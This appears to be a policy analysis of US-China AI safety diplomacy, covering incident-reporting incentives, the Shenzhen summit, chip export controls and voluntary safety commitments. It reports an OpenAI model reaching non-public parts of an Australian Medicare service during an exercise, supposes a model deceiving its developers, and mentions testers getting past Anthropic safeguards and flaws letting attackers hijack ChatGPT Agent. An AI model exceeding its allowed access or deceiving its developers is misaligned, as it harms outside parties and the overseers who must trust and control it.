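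An incident that OpenAI disclosed shows why agreeing on common standards is hard. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records about individual patients. If a Chinese company's model did the same to an American agency, officials could argue that China didn't have to report it because nobody was hurt, or that it did because an AI system had broken into a foreign government's computers.

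In many of these cases, a state will probably report an incident only if doing so serves its own interests. Suppose reporting does the state 1 unit of harm, through embarrassment and by revealing a weakness, while staying silent does it 20 units of harm if a rival discovers the incident and mistakes it for an attack. Reporting is then worthwhile only if the chance of that happening is above 5%. The chance is easily that high when an AI agent is loose in the rival's power grid. It is lower when a model deceives its own developers inside a company's network, because the rival will probably never hear of it, even though that incident might reveal far more about how dangerous advanced AI has become.

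Keeping reports confidential would help. If it reduced what a state loses by reporting from 1 to 0.2, the threshold would fall from 5% to 1%. Even so, the channel is likely to carry warnings about accidents that cross borders but few about those that don't. It could prevent an accidental war, which is reason enough to have it, but it wouldn't let either state check whether the other was developing AI carefully.

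### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). It was their third meeting of the year. They discussed AI, but the two governments gave noticeably different accounts of what they had agreed.

Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement's scope is unclear because Bessent first applied it to "any military decisions" and then to "major" military actions. The narrower wording could leave out a drone choosing a single target. Part of the agreement wasn't new, since Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans should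 control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

In the official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, 杨 and 王 (2026) report Xi as saying that China and the United States should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and should keep AI under human control. They report no pledge about military AI. They also report that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but they don't describe what it would contain on AI. In their account, the leaders also used different terms, with Trump calling for more cooperation on "super intelligence" and Xi talking about artificial intelligence.

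BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a bigger breakthrough, but the site is a news aggregator, and its phrase "minimum guardrails" doesn't appear in the Chinese account or in what Bessent told CNBC. Without a text or a list of the guardrails, it would be unwise to count this as an agreed standard.

The leaders met in November, but it isn't clear whether the dialogue took place. Two days before the summit, the governments still hadn't announced a separate date for the dialogue. Neither the Chinese account nor Reuters' reports from Shenzhen describe a session of it, an exchange of testing methods or a working incident channel. Officials may have met privately, but their governments haven't published a result that others can rely on.

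### Competition on the same day

In the same week, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies can rent. The rule took effect on the day of the summit, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). The US government was also considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese AI models.

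These controls are the closest either country has come to limiting AI development, and the United States imposes them on China rather than itself. Bessent was open about the aim, saying that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He also said that competition wouldn't affect the agreement on human involvement in military decisions. He may be right, since keeping a human in charge of a missile launch wouldn't make either country fall behind in AI, but competition would affect a rule that slowed development.

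The controls may also be losing some of their value in bargaining. Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced AI chip that Chinese companies could still buy under licence. But Bessent said they had ordered few because China was trying to build its own chips, though he thought China was many years behind.

Both countries are also building coalitions. A journalist asked China's Foreign Ministry about an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States had signed with nine countries, and its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that AI belonged to all humanity and that countries shouldn't form closed and exclusive circles (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai, a few days after the Trump administration published an action plan that criticised Chinese influence over international standards.

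The wider summits have shown the same split. In Paris in February 2025, China signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain refused. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI. China is more willing to endorse international rules, but it is also behind in the AI race, which gives it more reason to favor rules that might slow the leader.

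Trade roughly shows how the United States and China keep their promises to each other. AsiaOne reports that China was on course to meet its 2026 soybean pledge but had made only a fraction of the other farm purchases it promised. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese official, said China had learned to carry out its promises step by step, which lets it hold something back in case Washington takes a harder line.

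States that distrust each other can sensibly cooperate by exchanging concessions in small steps, so that neither loses much if the other cheats on the next one. This works for soybeans, which a buyer can order one shipload at a time, and it would work for some AI measures, such as sharing testing methods one by one. A pause in AI development is harder to divide into steps, especially if a rival could gain a lasting lead by breaking it for a few months.

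### Have the commitments changed what developers do?

Testing provides the clearest evidence that common practices change conduct. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take control of the computer during a session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic also redesigned part of its safeguards after American and British government testers found a way around them.

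These improvements were real but easy, because both companies wanted to find the flaws and could fix them without giving up a product or months of work. A better test of a common practice would be whether a developer delayed or cancelled a release because of an agreement with a foreign government. None of the American or Chinese statements about the dialogue gives an example of this.

Voluntary promises have a mixed record. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish frameworks stating which risks they would consider intolerable. Twenty companies eventually signed, three of them Chinese. By late 2025 the American evaluation organisation METR counted twelve companies that had published such a policy, including none of the three Chinese signatories. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Sixty British members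 of parliament later accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, which the company denied.

In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how far their public behaviour matched their earlier voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. The average score was 53% overall but only 17% on securing model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. The researchers could count only what companies had disclosed, so some may have had good security that they didn't describe. But a rival government would have the same trouble telling those companies from ones with poor security.

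Less is known about China. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed domestic safety commitments that resemble the Seoul ones and include promises to test models for dangers. Outsiders can't easily tell what the companies did afterwards. China's registration system does affect conduct, because a company can't legally launch a public chatbot without registering, but it would do so even without an international standard.

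### A common minimum, or another contest?

Several developments support an optimistic view. American and Chinese companies use the same management standard, and both governments talk about keeping AI under human control. China's framework covers some of the same extreme risks as the European code. All three powers now have some form of testing before release and some duty to report incidents, though the American duty comes from a state rather than the federal government. Hardly any of this existed in 2022. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, thinks the United States and China could start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder this. George Chen, a consultant who spoke to Ng, thinks that starting with an easier trade issue, such as farm goods, could build trust for harder subjects like AI.

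On a pessimistic reading, governments use standards to compete, and officials praise common rules because those rules might favour their own companies or slow another country's. The United States has told its testing centre to promote American dominance, the EU is writing its own standards because the international one doesn't fit its law, and China wants a new world body to have its headquarters in Shanghai. Each side also uses its own name for the technology.

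States can fight over whose rule wins and still want a common rule. But unlike a telephone standard, an agreed safety test would not be self-enforcing. So far the major powers have converged on measures that are easy to adopt or useful at home, but not on any that would make one of them lose its position in the AI race.

A common minimum is therefore probably forming, but it does not amount to restraint. It may still be worth having, because a shared definition of a serious incident would make the alert channel usable, and a later, stricter agreement could refer to agreed testing methods. But the minimum is fragile while it depends on a few officials and a trade truce. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new chip controls and an unfinished tariff deal as threats to the thaw.

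Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026, and the truce expires on 10 January. It would be more informative if the two governments named the officials who will answer the incident channel, published a common list of what they must report, or set a date for their experts to compare tests than if they only promised again to keep talking.
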